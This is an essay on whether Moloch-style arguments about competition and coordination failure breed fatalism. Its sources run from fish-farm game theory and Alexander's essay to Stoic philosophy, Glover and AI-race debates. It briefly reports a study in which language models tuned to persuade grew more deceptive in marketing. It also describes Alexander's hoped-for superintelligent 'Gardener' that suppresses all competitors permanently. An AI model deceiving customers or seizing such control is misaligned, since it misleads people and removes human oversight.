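# The fatalism objection to Moloch-style arguments about coordination failure

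## Coordination failure, the Moloch essay and the objection to it

A Moloch-style argument attributes a bad outcome to competition rather than to anyone's intentions. Factory owners who would all like to pay better wages keep them low because a cheaper rival would take their customers, and countries that would all like smaller armies keep large ones because a neighbour has one. The name comes from Scott Alexander's long blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), and writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the argument to the race among companies and states to build increasingly powerful systems. The fatalism objection is that people who keep hearing that nobody can leave a race stop trying to leave it, so the argument helps to bring about the outcome it describes.

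The vocabulary comes mostly from economics and game theory. A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could reach by acting together. It doesn't require competition. For example, hospitals whose record systems cannot exchange files, so that doctors repeat tests other doctors ran last week, may be in a coordination failure that gives none of them an advantage. A multipolar trap is a narrower concept, a competition in which each party must give up something it values to keep up, until all have lost it and none is ahead. "Multipolar" means that there are several parties and none can set the rules for the rest. A race to the bottom is the process that leads to this result. One competitor drops a standard to gain an advantage, the others match it, and the advantage disappears but the standard does not come back. People often use the phrase for governments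 that compete for businesses with lower taxes and looser rules.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of a multipolar trap. The police hold two suspects apart and press each to inform on the other. Whatever the other does, each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing, so both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Game theorists call keeping quiet "cooperating" and informing "defecting", and they label the four payoffs T (I defect, you cooperate), R (we both cooperate), P (we both defect) and S (I cooperate, you defect). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Because T > R and P > S, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but because R > P, both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

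### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander wrote his favourite example around 2012, before the essay, in a long reply to doctrinaire libertarians that he reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). In it, a thousand identical fish farms with competing owners share a lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste pollutes the lake enough to cost every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

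If *n* farms run no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *n* dollars a month and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*. Alexander gives the figures for 0, 1, 400 and 1,000 unfiltered farms, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
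| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

When every farm filters, each makes $700 a month. Then one farmer, whom Alexander calls Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, while the other 999 farms lose a dollar each. His neighbours notice that he is making $999 to their $699 and do the same. Once 300 farms have stopped filtering, the defectors are back to making $700, and each further defection leaves them worse off than when everyone filtered. When the last filter goes off, nobody makes anything. No farm can reverse this alone, since it would lose $299 a month if it filtered while the other 999 did not. For one farm against all the rest, the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, with T at $999, R at $700, P at $0 and S at −$299.

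Steve then tries persuasion. Everyone signs a Filter Pact except Mike, who now makes $999 while the signatories make $699, and the pact unravels as the earlier cooperation did. Dividing the water into private plots would not help either, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who does not filter. Any certain penalty above $299 a month makes filtering the better choice for every farm, whatever the others do, so no farm has to pay it. A thousand farmers with an enforcer can therefore escape, at almost no cost, a trap that a single farmer cannot. Alexander doubted that they would manage without one. He pointed to the fishermen who went on catching northern cod until the fishery collapsed, much as the ecologist Garrett Hardin had said in 1968 that herders would ruin a shared pasture.

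### The essay and its name

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes under a pen name, published the Moloch essay on Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He asks why a system survives when everybody inside it hates it, and discusses fourteen cases, including fish farms, sweatshops, arms races, cancer cells, scientific journals and the United States Congress. In ten of them, competition is so fierce that anyone who won't sacrifice their other values is eliminated. In the other four, something such as social stigma limits the competition, and the system merely continues to waste resources. He finds the same pattern in all fourteen, in which people competing for one thing get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing another. Those who take it prosper, and eventually everyone has the same relative position as before but is worse off in absolute terms.

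The linguist Mark Liberman traced the name in a 2025 Language Log post, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, after it appeared in the title of a computer science paper. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice their children. The second part of Allen Ginsberg's 1955 poem *Howl* asks what has destroyed people's minds and answers by repeating the name 39 times. Liberman adds that Ginsberg got the idea from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Alexander took from the poem the picture of a civilization as a single creature with a will. He was explicit that nobody believes in the demon, and that talking about the system as if it were an agent shows how little of an agent it is. In his essay, Moloch offers power to those who throw what they love most into the fire. Some commentators treat Moloch as another word for capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was a large part of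 it, but tumours and arms races also fit the pattern.

Alexander worried in the essay that technology weakens whatever has so far limited these traps, such as spare resources, the limits of the human body, and the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters. He hoped that an AI that was much more intelligent than people and shared human values, which he called a Gardener, could end the competition for good. Researchers who already worried about advanced AI became interested in the essay. In a post called *Moloch*, a writer at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, recommended it to readers and said the institute might research the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, called a chapter of one of his books *Moloch's Toolbox*.

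By 2023 the name had reached a wider public. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now works on catastrophic risks, explained it in a Clearer Thinking podcast episode, *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). She described Moloch as the god of unhealthy competition, usually at work in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. One of her examples was the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do more or less any mental work a person can. She said Google DeepMind had the race to itself until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, and that each new entrant pushed the others to put more into progress and less into safety. The paper that puzzled Liberman, by Batu El and James Zou, applied the idea to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. El and Zou tuned language models to win over simulated audiences and found, for instance, that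 a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a pattern they called Moloch's bargain.

### The objection in four premises

Different critics have pressed different parts of the fatalism objection. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Moloch-style writing presents races as inescapable.
2. Its audience comes to believe that rivals will race and that restraint is useless.
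3. That belief leads them to race, or to give up on agreements that might end the race.
4. The writing therefore helps to cause what it deplores, and its writers should change it or drop it.

It is easy to find quotations that seem to support the charge of inescapability. In an interview quoted by the sociologist Mark Carrigan, the physicist Max Tegmark said of the race to AGI that Moloch is tricking people and that "we still have no choice but to fall for it". Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, complained that Tegmark was using folklore where he needed political economy, and sometimes spoke as if Moloch were a real force in the world. But Tegmark was campaigning at the time for a pause in training the largest AI systems, so he can hardly have meant the sentence literally.

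The blogger at Nintil, who went through the essay example by example, found it too pessimistic because it assumes that people are 100 per cent selfish, when even 95 per cent would change the result. One of Alexander's examples is an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anybody who refuses or objects. Nintil replies that somebody would say at a family dinner that the system is mad, the relatives would not kill one another, and each would learn that the others agree. The same conversation would then spread from friend to friend until the rule collapsed. This objection works against the example as Alexander wrote it, but it is weaker against races between companies or armies, which do not talk to each other as relatives and friends do.

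Many people believe an AI race is unstoppable. The usual reasoning, which appeared in TIME, is that if the careful laboratories do not sprint, a more reckless one will get there first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects to the widespread assumption that each side would rather build the technology whatever the other does. In *An easy coordination problem?*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls it common wisdom that agreeing not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard, and asks what would stop four company heads from sitting down together when they all say the danger is huge.

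It is much less clear that Moloch-style writing caused this belief. Arms-race reasoning was common decades before Alexander's essay appeared in 2014, and there is little testimony about the essay's effect. One reader wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had fundamentally changed their view of the world, because so much of what is wrong "is the fault of no one". This reader had changed their mind about blame, but did not say whether they had also lost hope.

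Grace (2022) is again the best source on what the belief does to people. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she describes a field in which people would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss the idea of slowing AI down almost without discussion. One reason she had heard was that slowing down is futile, and she credits Alexander with the worry that coordinating anything with the whole world looks wildly tricky. She warns that she sees the field through "a one-person window". The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, makes a similar charge about governments in *The AGI Mythology*, arguing that talk of AGI lends AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives officials an excuse to do nothing. It is criticizing AGI discourse as a whole, and Moloch-style writing is a small part of that.

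The fatalism objection has to show that pessimism changes what people do. In the lake example, a farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter whether all of his neighbours filter or none do, so his forecast about them makes no difference to that choice. A gloomy essay therefore cannot cause anyone to defect in a pure prisoner's dilemma, because they would have defected anyway. Forecasts do affect whether farmers back a King of the Lake, since a farmer who is sure that no such rule could hold will not bother to campaign for it. They would also matter if the real situation were a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice for anyone who expects the other side to cooperate.

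The dialogue *Meditations on Mot* comes close to the objection's conclusion about what writers should do, but by a different argument. One of its two speakers, Carl, proposes blaming the world's troubles on Mot, a Canaanite god who stands for the lack of technology. His friend finds this silly because everyone starts without technology, and Carl answers that the same is true of coordination. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop treating him as a cause.

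Two replies come up most often. Defenders say that Moloch-style arguments are diagnostic because they identify the incentives behind an outcome, and so what would have to change. On Clearer Thinking, for example, Boeree lists heavier penalties, better information and a governing body as ways out. Others accept the gloomy reading and say that some races are unavoidable. The blogger act65 (2025) says this of AGI in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, arguing that visible damage eventually pushes countries to cooperate over fish stocks or the climate, but that with AGI such damage would come too slowly or not at all.

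## What fatalism is and what it is not

Fatalism about an outcome is the belief that it will be the same whatever anyone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word ordinarily means resignation before something that people think inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the wider doctrine that nobody has the power to do anything except what they actually do. A contributor to the Blog of the APA, in *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), complained that critics waste their time refuting the cruder idea that human action has no influence on the future, since nobody is defending it. That idea is "barely coherent" as a claim about everything, as Craig (1998) put it in *Fatalism*, but it makes sense as a claim about a single outcome and is sometimes true. For example, everyone alive today will eventually die, whatever their doctors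 do.

A fatalist about an outcome believes that nobody can control it, not just that he can't control it himself. The fatalist at the start of the philosopher Richard Taylor's 1962 paper, *Fatalism*, thinks that what happens next year is not up to him, while Conee, in *Fatalism*, describes fated things as out of anyone's control. A shopkeeper who believes he cannot stop inflation is right, but he would be a fatalist only if he thought the central bank could not stop it either.

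### Pessimism, determinism and conditional forecasts

Pessimism is a low estimate of the chance of success, whereas fatalism is the belief that effort doesn't change that chance. Suppose a treaty has a 5 per cent chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it and a 9 per cent chance if people do. Pessimism is justified because the treaty will probably fail even with a campaign, but fatalism is mistaken because campaigning nearly doubles the chance. Whether the increase justifies the campaign depends on what the treaty would achieve and what the campaign would require. If the treaty would save 100,000 lives, the campaign would save 4,000 on average.

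| Chance without a campaign | Chance with a campaign | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | The pessimist |
| 5% | 5% | The pessimist and the fatalist |
| 60% | 90% | Neither |
| 95% | 95% | The fatalist |

The last row shows that a fatalist can be optimistic. A supporter who is certain the treaty will pass has as little reason to campaign as one who is certain it will fail. A single overall forecast also leaves out information a campaigner needs. If there is a one in four chance that anyone will organise the campaign in the first row, the treaty's overall chance of passing is 6 per cent, and someone who knows only that figure cannot tell whether campaigning would help.

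Causal determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this from fatalism, the thesis that events are destined to occur "no matter what we do". If determinism is true, the delegates' votes on the treaty have causes that go back to before they were born, but the campaign is still one of those causes. Economists who explain low wages by competition are making a loosely deterministic claim about why factory owners choose as they do, not claiming that the choices have no effects. A multipolar trap could not exist if choices had no effects, since waste from the other farms ruins each fish farmer's water. A reliable forecast does not show that an event was fated either. Anyone can predict that most drivers will stop at a red light,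 but the drivers still stop because they decide to.

A conditional forecast leaves open whether its condition will hold. A person can be sure that companies will cut safety testing as long as no law requires it, and also think that such a law is likely. Fatalism adds two claims to the forecast. The first is that no such law will pass, which makes the forecast an unconditional prediction. The second is that nothing anyone does could affect whether it passes. People can easily slide from the forecast to the prediction without noticing, because they seldom repeat "unless somebody regulates them" when discussing unregulated markets.

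### The idle argument

The idle argument, as Greek philosophers called it, is an ancient argument for doing nothing. It confuses what will happen with what would happen whatever anyone did. Cicero reports it in *De Fato* (*On Fate*), with the example of a sick man deciding whether to send for a doctor.

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
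3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero thought the name fitting, because anybody who accepted the argument would never do anything. He also noticed that the argument works just as well without the word "fate" if it starts from the idea that "you will recover" has always been either true or false. Few people now believe in fate, but many still reason from the premise that something will happen anyway.

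The third-century BC Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything was fated, so he could not reply by denying fate. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". Some outcomes, he said, come about whatever a person does, but others are fated together with the actions that produce them. If it is fated that the wrestler Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. If the sick man will recover because a doctor treats him, then calling the doctor is as much fated as the recovery. Cicero's example of an outcome that comes about regardless is the death of Socrates on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this example inapt because the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die some day.

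Chrysippus argued that a fated recovery can still depend on treatment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains, it can be settled that the man will recover and also true that he would have died without a doctor. Philosophers still disagree about which step fails in the version without fate, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges Chrysippus's reply correct. The ancient philosopher Carneades did not accept it and thought that if everything has prior causes, nothing is in our power. His objection is about freedom and gives the sick man no reason to think that doctors are useless.

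The same reply works against the claim that "the race will happen whatever any company does". A race, like a wrestling match, needs participants. If companies do race to build powerful AI, it will be because boards approved budgets and engineers took jobs, so the claim cannot be true if it means that the race would happen whatever all of them did. But it may mean only that no single company can end the race by leaving it, and that can be true.

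The idle argument gives no reason why a patient who ignored the doctor would get well anyway. Chrysippus, like Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, compared people to a dog tied to a cart, which can follow willingly or be dragged but arrives either way. The comparison suggests that fate leads to the same result whatever people choose, though Chrysippus probably did not mean that. Competition can have a similar effect, because if one company turns down a profitable project, another may take it on.

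### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Leaders of AI companies, and weapons sellers before them, have argued that if they don't do something, someone else will. The argument holds for a single actor when someone else is ready to do the same thing just as soon and just as badly. If the replacement would need another year, refusing delays the result by a year. If the replacement would be more careful, refusing does some good even though the thing still gets built.

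The argument fails when it is applied to all the actors together. Suppose five companies are trying to build a dangerous system and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If one company withdraws, that chance falls to about 94 per cent, and if all five withdraw it falls to zero. Each company can say, almost truthfully, that its own withdrawal would change very little, but it doesn't follow that all five withdrawals would. The first lowers the chance by about three percentage points and the last lowers it by fifty. This assumes that the remaining companies carry on as before, whereas real rivals might speed up to fill the gap or relax because they have less to fear.

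Each member of a closed group who says "someone else would do it anyway" is relying on the other members. An agreement among all of them therefore removes the excuse, but only if nobody outside the group could do the work. If five American companies agreed to stop, they could still point to a Chinese one, and the same excuse would then apply between countries. Much of the disagreement over whether a race is avoidable is about whether any feasible agreement could cover everyone able to take part.

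The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he refused. Glover thought this argument very hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. He also found it alarming, since there will always be somebody willing to work as a hired killer.

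Many people would reply by asking what would happen if everyone did that. Glover rejected this reply. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the question has to describe the act in full. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took the job in cases where an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. Glover imagines a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be good if every state did. No other state follows, and the disarmed state is destroyed.

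Glover's own answer is to look at the decision's other effects. A scientist who cares about doing good can find more useful work elsewhere, while the person who takes the weapons job instead probably would not have looked for any. A refusal on principle slightly lowers the standing of such research among colleagues, and the scientist can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought people often overlook spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and still fewer buy it, and a small party that gains votes may look worth voting for. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but he thought anyone who cares about consequences should take possible spirals into account. In the five-company example, the second withdrawal matters twice as much as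 the first, so a company whose withdrawal led another to withdraw would have achieved far more than the three points from its own.

These considerations don't always favour refusing. Glover grants that a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work might do better to take the job. He is also unconvinced by a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel speech, that lies may come into the world but not through me, because other people may suffer when one person refuses to do wrong.

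The fish farms raise a different problem. If Steve, the first farmer to switch off his filter, switches it on again, nobody replaces the waste he stops putting in the lake. His contribution is just small. Glover has a story for this case too. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week their consciences trouble them, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it. Steve's waste costs each farm only a dollar a month, but there are a thousand farms on the lake, so he does $1,000 of damage to save $300.

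All of this assumes that only effects matter. Notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* raise the objection that someone who cares about fairness can think it wrong to leave the work to others even if doing so burdens nobody.

### Futility in politics

Politicians and scholars have been calling reform useless for at least two centuries. The economist Albert Hirschman collected their arguments against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. Opponents of each said that reform would produce the opposite of its intended effect (which Hirschman called the perversity thesis), change nothing (the futility thesis), or endanger something already won (the jeopardy thesis).

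People who make futility arguments usually appeal to a law of society that reform supposedly cannot change. The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto thought that giving everyone the vote would change little, because a small elite rules under any system. The American economist George Stigler argued that public spending mainly benefits the middle class, whatever its official purpose. Hirschman thought the charge of futility was more insulting than the charge of perversity, because reformers whose plans backfire have at least shown that they can affect something.

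Albert Hirschman saw that perversity and futility arguments against reform require opposite pictures of the world. Perversity assumes that society responds strongly to reforms, but in the wrong direction, while futility assumes that it hardly responds at all. People who argue about AI often mix the two up. Someone who says that a pause is pointless because others will carry on is making a futility argument. Someone who says that a pause would hand the lead to a more reckless company is making something closer to a perversity argument, which assumes that one company's choice matters a great deal. The familiar argument that careful laboratories must move fast so that careless ones don't get there first is therefore not fatalism, though it may be mistaken about which action would help.

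Believing that an outcome is certain doesn't always make people stop trying, at least when they like the outcome. Hirschman noted that progressives, including Marxists, had long claimed that the laws of history were on their side, and that people find this belief encouraging.

A futility argument can be correct, because some reforms change nothing. Recognising one is still a reason to ask what mechanism would cancel out the effort.

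### Dafoe on competition and technology

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rescue a more careful version of technological determinism. The term refers, roughly, to the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe reviewed 60 works on the subject, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest in each of three leading journals, and judged that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss claims they reject. Dotson (2015) examines the social conditions that lead people to believe a technology is unavoidable, which is a separate question from whether it is.

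Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Some combinations of technologies and the institutions built around them bring a society more wealth or military strength than others. Societies with weaker combinations come under pressure from stronger rivals and either adapt or lose ground, which can happen without anyone wanting it. Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. A generation later, a new government was building railways and had introduced conscription.

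The room for choice depends on the scale of analysis. Within a single company or decade, people argue about designs, and some reject a technology altogether. Over centuries and continents, the pattern looks much more fixed. Dafoe thought that scholars who stress human choice and those who stress the force of technology could therefore both be right, each at their own scale.

His claim supports a good deal of pessimism about what one company or country can do by itself, but it is conditional. Competition narrows choice as long as it is intense, the technology gives a real advantage, and nobody can bind all the competitors. Japan's rulers could not bind the American navy, whereas the fish farmers could accept a King of the Lake. Competition also favours only what strengthens the adopter. An AI system that destroyed its builder along with everyone else would be no advantage, though a company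 that misjudged the danger might still build it.

If nobody could change the conditions of a particular race, the fatalist would be right about that race, and no essay could be blamed for the result. Anyone who makes the fatalism objection therefore has to show that someone can still change those conditions.

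## Does the Moloch essay diagnose or predict?

The fatalism objection starts with the claim that Moloch-style writers present races as inescapable. Whether this is true of the essay that gave the argument its name depends on what kind of claims Alexander was making, and he made several kinds. Someone watching the fish farmers switch off their filters could explain why they do it, forecast what they will do if nothing changes, or declare that the lake is doomed.

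| Reading | What the writer claims | What would show the writer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Farmers pollute because a filter costs $300 a month and saves its owner $1 | A heavy and certain fine comes in, and they pollute anyway |
| Conditional forecast | Unless somebody punishes polluters, every filter will go off | Farmers on a lake with no penalties keep filtering for years |
| Unconditional prediction | Every filter will go off | The filters stay on, for whatever reason |

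A reader can tell a conditional forecast from an unconditional prediction by checking whether the writer states a condition, whether anybody could change it, and what evidence would count against the claim. A clean lake with an inspector refutes the unconditional prediction that every lake will be polluted, but it does not refute the conditional forecast, which covers only lakes without inspectors.

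Some conditional forecasts are in effect unconditional. If the condition is that the farmers all become saints, a farmer has as much reason to sell the farm as if there were no condition. Other conditions are too loose to test. Suppose a writer predicts that the filters will go off unless the farmers coordinate. If the filters stay on, the writer can always reply that the farmers must have coordinated, so nothing could show the forecast to be wrong. The fatalism objection applies when a writer predicts the outcome unconditionally or sets a condition that nobody could meet.

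### The traps and what holds them back

Most of the first half of the essay is diagnosis. After ten examples of fierce competition, Alexander writes that the competitors know they will all end up worse off, but "given insufficient coordination it's impossible to avoid". That condition is too vague to test, but he is more specific in the individual examples. Clothing manufacturers might pay their workers more if each had an ironclad guarantee that no rival would undercut it. Families where both parents work to outbid others for houses near good schools could stop if a government banned second jobs, and they would end up in the same houses as before. A truly effective world government would soon end military build-ups. None of these conditions is easy to meet, and few people would want to ban second jobs, but in each case the reader learns what would have to change.

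Scott Alexander describes nearly every trap twice, once "from a god's-eye-view", where the solution is obvious, and once "from within the system", where nobody can reach it. He uses the second phrase in two senses. In the arms-race example it means, correctly, that no country can impose peace unilaterally. In the clothing example he writes that there is no way to bring in a living wage from within the system. A single manufacturer can't do it, but trade unions and parliaments are inside the system too, and a few pages later he says that regulation is the solution when companies harm their workers. He there treats what is true of each member of the group as true of all of them together. People who say "if we do not build it, someone else will" make the same mistake.

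Alexander compares institutions to rivers. He thinks that anyone who knows a society's incentives can predict its institutions, just as anyone who knows the terrain can predict where the water will run. People can also dig canals, meaning they can change the incentives, but they only do so when they have an incentive to, "which is not always". This leaves room for reform, but a reformer has to explain who would have an incentive to change them, and a diagnosis of only the original incentives doesn't include that explanation.

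He then asks why life isn't much worse, and gives one good reason and three "bad reasons", which he calls bad because they may not last.

- Spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat like kings until the rest arrive.
- Physical limits. A slave owner who never lets his slaves sleep gets less work out of them.
- Competition that rewards people for giving others what they want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept.

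The good reason is coordination, which he breaks down into an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments have both, and so do students who agree not to cheat and shun anyone who does. His other examples are guilds, religions, friendships and criminal gangs. All of these can fall into traps of their own, since their members compete for jobs and status. He ends with a choice between freedom, which leaves people stuck in traps, and central power, which risks another Stalin, and he calls it a really hard problem. Posing that choice implies that he thinks the traps can be escaped.

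### Where the river ends

The argument becomes a forecast when Alexander turns to technology. Stimulant drugs and satellite tracking would remove some limits on how hard an owner can drive a slave. Once robots can pick coffee, a plantation in Ethiopia no longer needs to satisfy human workers. He thinks the internet may help people coordinate, but only while the coordinators have more than half of the available force, and only if nobody has invented a way to make coordination impossible. He worried that a government might one day need to close untraceable markets after a nuclear or biological attack and be unable to.

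His conclusion makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. The first, stated without conditions, is that human powers of coordination will not be "nearly up to the task". The second is that "absent an extraordinary effort to divert it", the river will reach the sea in one of two places. In one, a superintelligence fills the universe with something worthless, such as paper clips. In the other, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, software copies of human minds compete so hard that they edit out everything in themselves that isn't useful for work. The two claims are consistent only if the extraordinary effort is something other than people coordinating better.

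This conditional forecast is hard to test. Alexander gives no date and describes what happens as technology "approaches infinity", so a century in which people escaped most of their traps would not prove him wrong. He could attribute their escape to the spare resources of what he calls, following Hanson, the dream time.

### The Gardener

Alexander next imagines a country that tries to opt out of the competition by subordinating its economy to human interests and banning research on biological weapons, nanotechnology and strong AI. The rest of the world does none of this. The country can lose to its competitors, join the race to the bottom, or spend more and more of its resources on defence. His verdict is "Gotcha! You die anyway!" He writes that the only way to stop competition from gradually destroying everything people value is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes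 for human values".

He thought this was within reach. A machine smarter than people could design one smarter still, and the cycle might run so fast that a single system would get far enough ahead to suppress all its competitors for good. If several systems were likely to reach that level at the same time, "we would be super-doomed". He was sure that something of this kind was coming. He wrote that people were going to lift something to Heaven in the very near future, and that it might be Moloch or something on their side.

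Alexander is not fatalistic about the outcome. He thinks the people who build the machine will determine whether the future contains art or only paper clips. He closes by praising the best minds of his generation for getting to work on the problem, and readers have cited the essay as a reason for doing the same. He is pessimistic only about ordinary human institutions over the long run, and thinks voters, regulators and diplomats can delay a bad outcome but never secure a good one. AI researchers can find the essay encouraging, but for most other readers its practical advice is hard to distinguish from despair.

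A passage near the end suggests otherwise. Alongside Moloch, Alexander introduces Elua, a god from a series of fantasy novels who stands for love, art and "all soft and fragile things". Elua commands no monsters and ought to have lost long ago, "but somehow Elua is still here". Alexander writes that no one knows exactly how, and that those who oppose Elua tend to meet with unfortunate accidents. It is strange that he calls this a mystery, since he had already spent several pages explaining what holds the traps back.

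### Replies from people who expect more of people

The blogger at Nintil, who accused Alexander of assuming that people are wholly selfish, also proposed a solution for the lake that works even if they are. The farmers write a contract that binds nobody until all thousand have signed, and they register it with a court that can fine anyone who breaks it. Mike wrecked the earlier Filter Pact by staying out of it, but he gains nothing by staying out of this contract, because his refusal cancels it and nobody earns anything. If he signs, he makes $700 a month when everyone else signs too, and he loses nothing if somebody refuses.

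The contract needs a court to enforce it, as the blogger admits, so the court acts as a King of the Lake with narrower powers. The contract also gives every farmer a veto. A farmer could refuse to sign until each of the others paid him $100 a month. He would then make $100,600 a month and they would make $600 each, which is still more than they would make if the deal collapsed. The blogger leaves that dispute to the court. No court has power over all countries, so the solution is much easier to use within a country than between countries.

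He also objected to comparing economies with blind natural processes, because people can see a meteorite coming and act before it lands, which evolution can't do. As evidence that people often act in time, he cited studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, though he granted some evidence of one in labour law. Writing at the end of 2015, he also pointed to shrinking nuclear stockpiles and to countries that manage without an army. European governments have raised their military budgets a good deal since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the arms-race part of his evidence now looks weaker.

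Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) traces the despair to people unknowingly treating nearly all of life as a perfectly competitive market. Such a market has, among other things, many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and no hidden information. The price falls to the cost of production, and a seller who spends anything on other values goes out of business. On this model, anyone who can become stronger by sacrificing something must do so. Mowshowitz goes through the essay's examples and finds that the world mostly doesn't work this way. Most capitalists pay more than the minimum wage. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break. The United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on their armies, whereas an irresistible arms race would force them to spend more. He concedes that the United States Congress does fit the model.

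This may not refute much, since Alexander never denied that life was tolerable in 2014 and listed reasons for it. But he did make one near-term forecast that people can check. If coffee growers found a pesticide that raised their yields and secretly made customers ill, he wrote, they would "of course" sacrifice their customers' health. Mowshowitz answers that poisons don't keep getting into the coffee. Similar things do sometimes happen. In 2008 Chinese dairy suppliers were adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk so that it would pass protein tests, and infants died. The government then arrested those responsible and tightened the rules. Cases like that support a much weaker forecast, that producers will sacrifice customers' health until somebody finds out.

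Mowshowitz also suspects, though he says he hasn't yet justified it, that people often give up what they value to be seen doing it, and that the sacrifice rarely makes them more efficient. An employee who answers emails at midnight to look committed might be an example. If Mowshowitz is right, many supposed traps have a different cause from the one Alexander identified. To escape them, people would need to stop admiring the sacrifice, which a remedy aimed at competition wouldn't achieve.

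Both critics make an exception for advanced AI. The Nintil blogger expects today's traps to become history, but he leaves the problems of emulated minds and a badly made superintelligence unsolved. Mowshowitz grants that humanity's habit of putting off disaster won't work against an AGI. So neither offers reassurance about what frightened Alexander most. Their argument applies to the years before such a system exists, when the competitors are still people. A handful of AI companies selling different products, in a business that takes billions of dollars to enter, is far from perfect competition.

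### What a Gardener leaves out

Carl, the speaker in *Meditations on Mot* who wants to stop treating Moloch as a cause, thinks the mistake lies in Alexander's idea of coordination. If the opposite of a trap is a garden, where one gardener decides where everything goes, then coordinating means putting someone in charge. Alexander did praise monarchy in these terms, as the one existing system whose ruler stands outside every competition, though he saw the danger of obeying one man's whims. Readers on the forum LessWrong replied that kings must keep their generals and officials loyal and fend off rivals all their lives. The Nintil blogger added that a king competes with other kings, so the argument works only for a monarch of the whole world.

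Carl prefers to compare coordination with science, engineering and computer security. Like science, it needs concepts that nobody has thought of yet. He thinks the limited liability company, which lets strangers invest together without risking everything they own, did as much for prosperity as the steam engine. Like engineering, coordination takes years of dull work on details, such as building trust and getting the parties to use the same procedures. And as with security, someone will try to hijack whatever people build, as fascists did when they took their name from a bundle of sticks that is stronger than any single stick.

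His friend Allen says that Moloch appeals to him because coordination seems so achievable, since people could just agree if they wanted to enough. Carl calls this a seductive appeal to magic. Carl's complaint is almost the reverse of the fatalism objection, because here the essay has made a reader too hopeful. The two complaints are compatible. If coordinating means that everyone agrees at once or that one ruler decides for them all, it is simple to describe but nearly impossible to arrange, so a reader could come away either hopeful or fatalistic.

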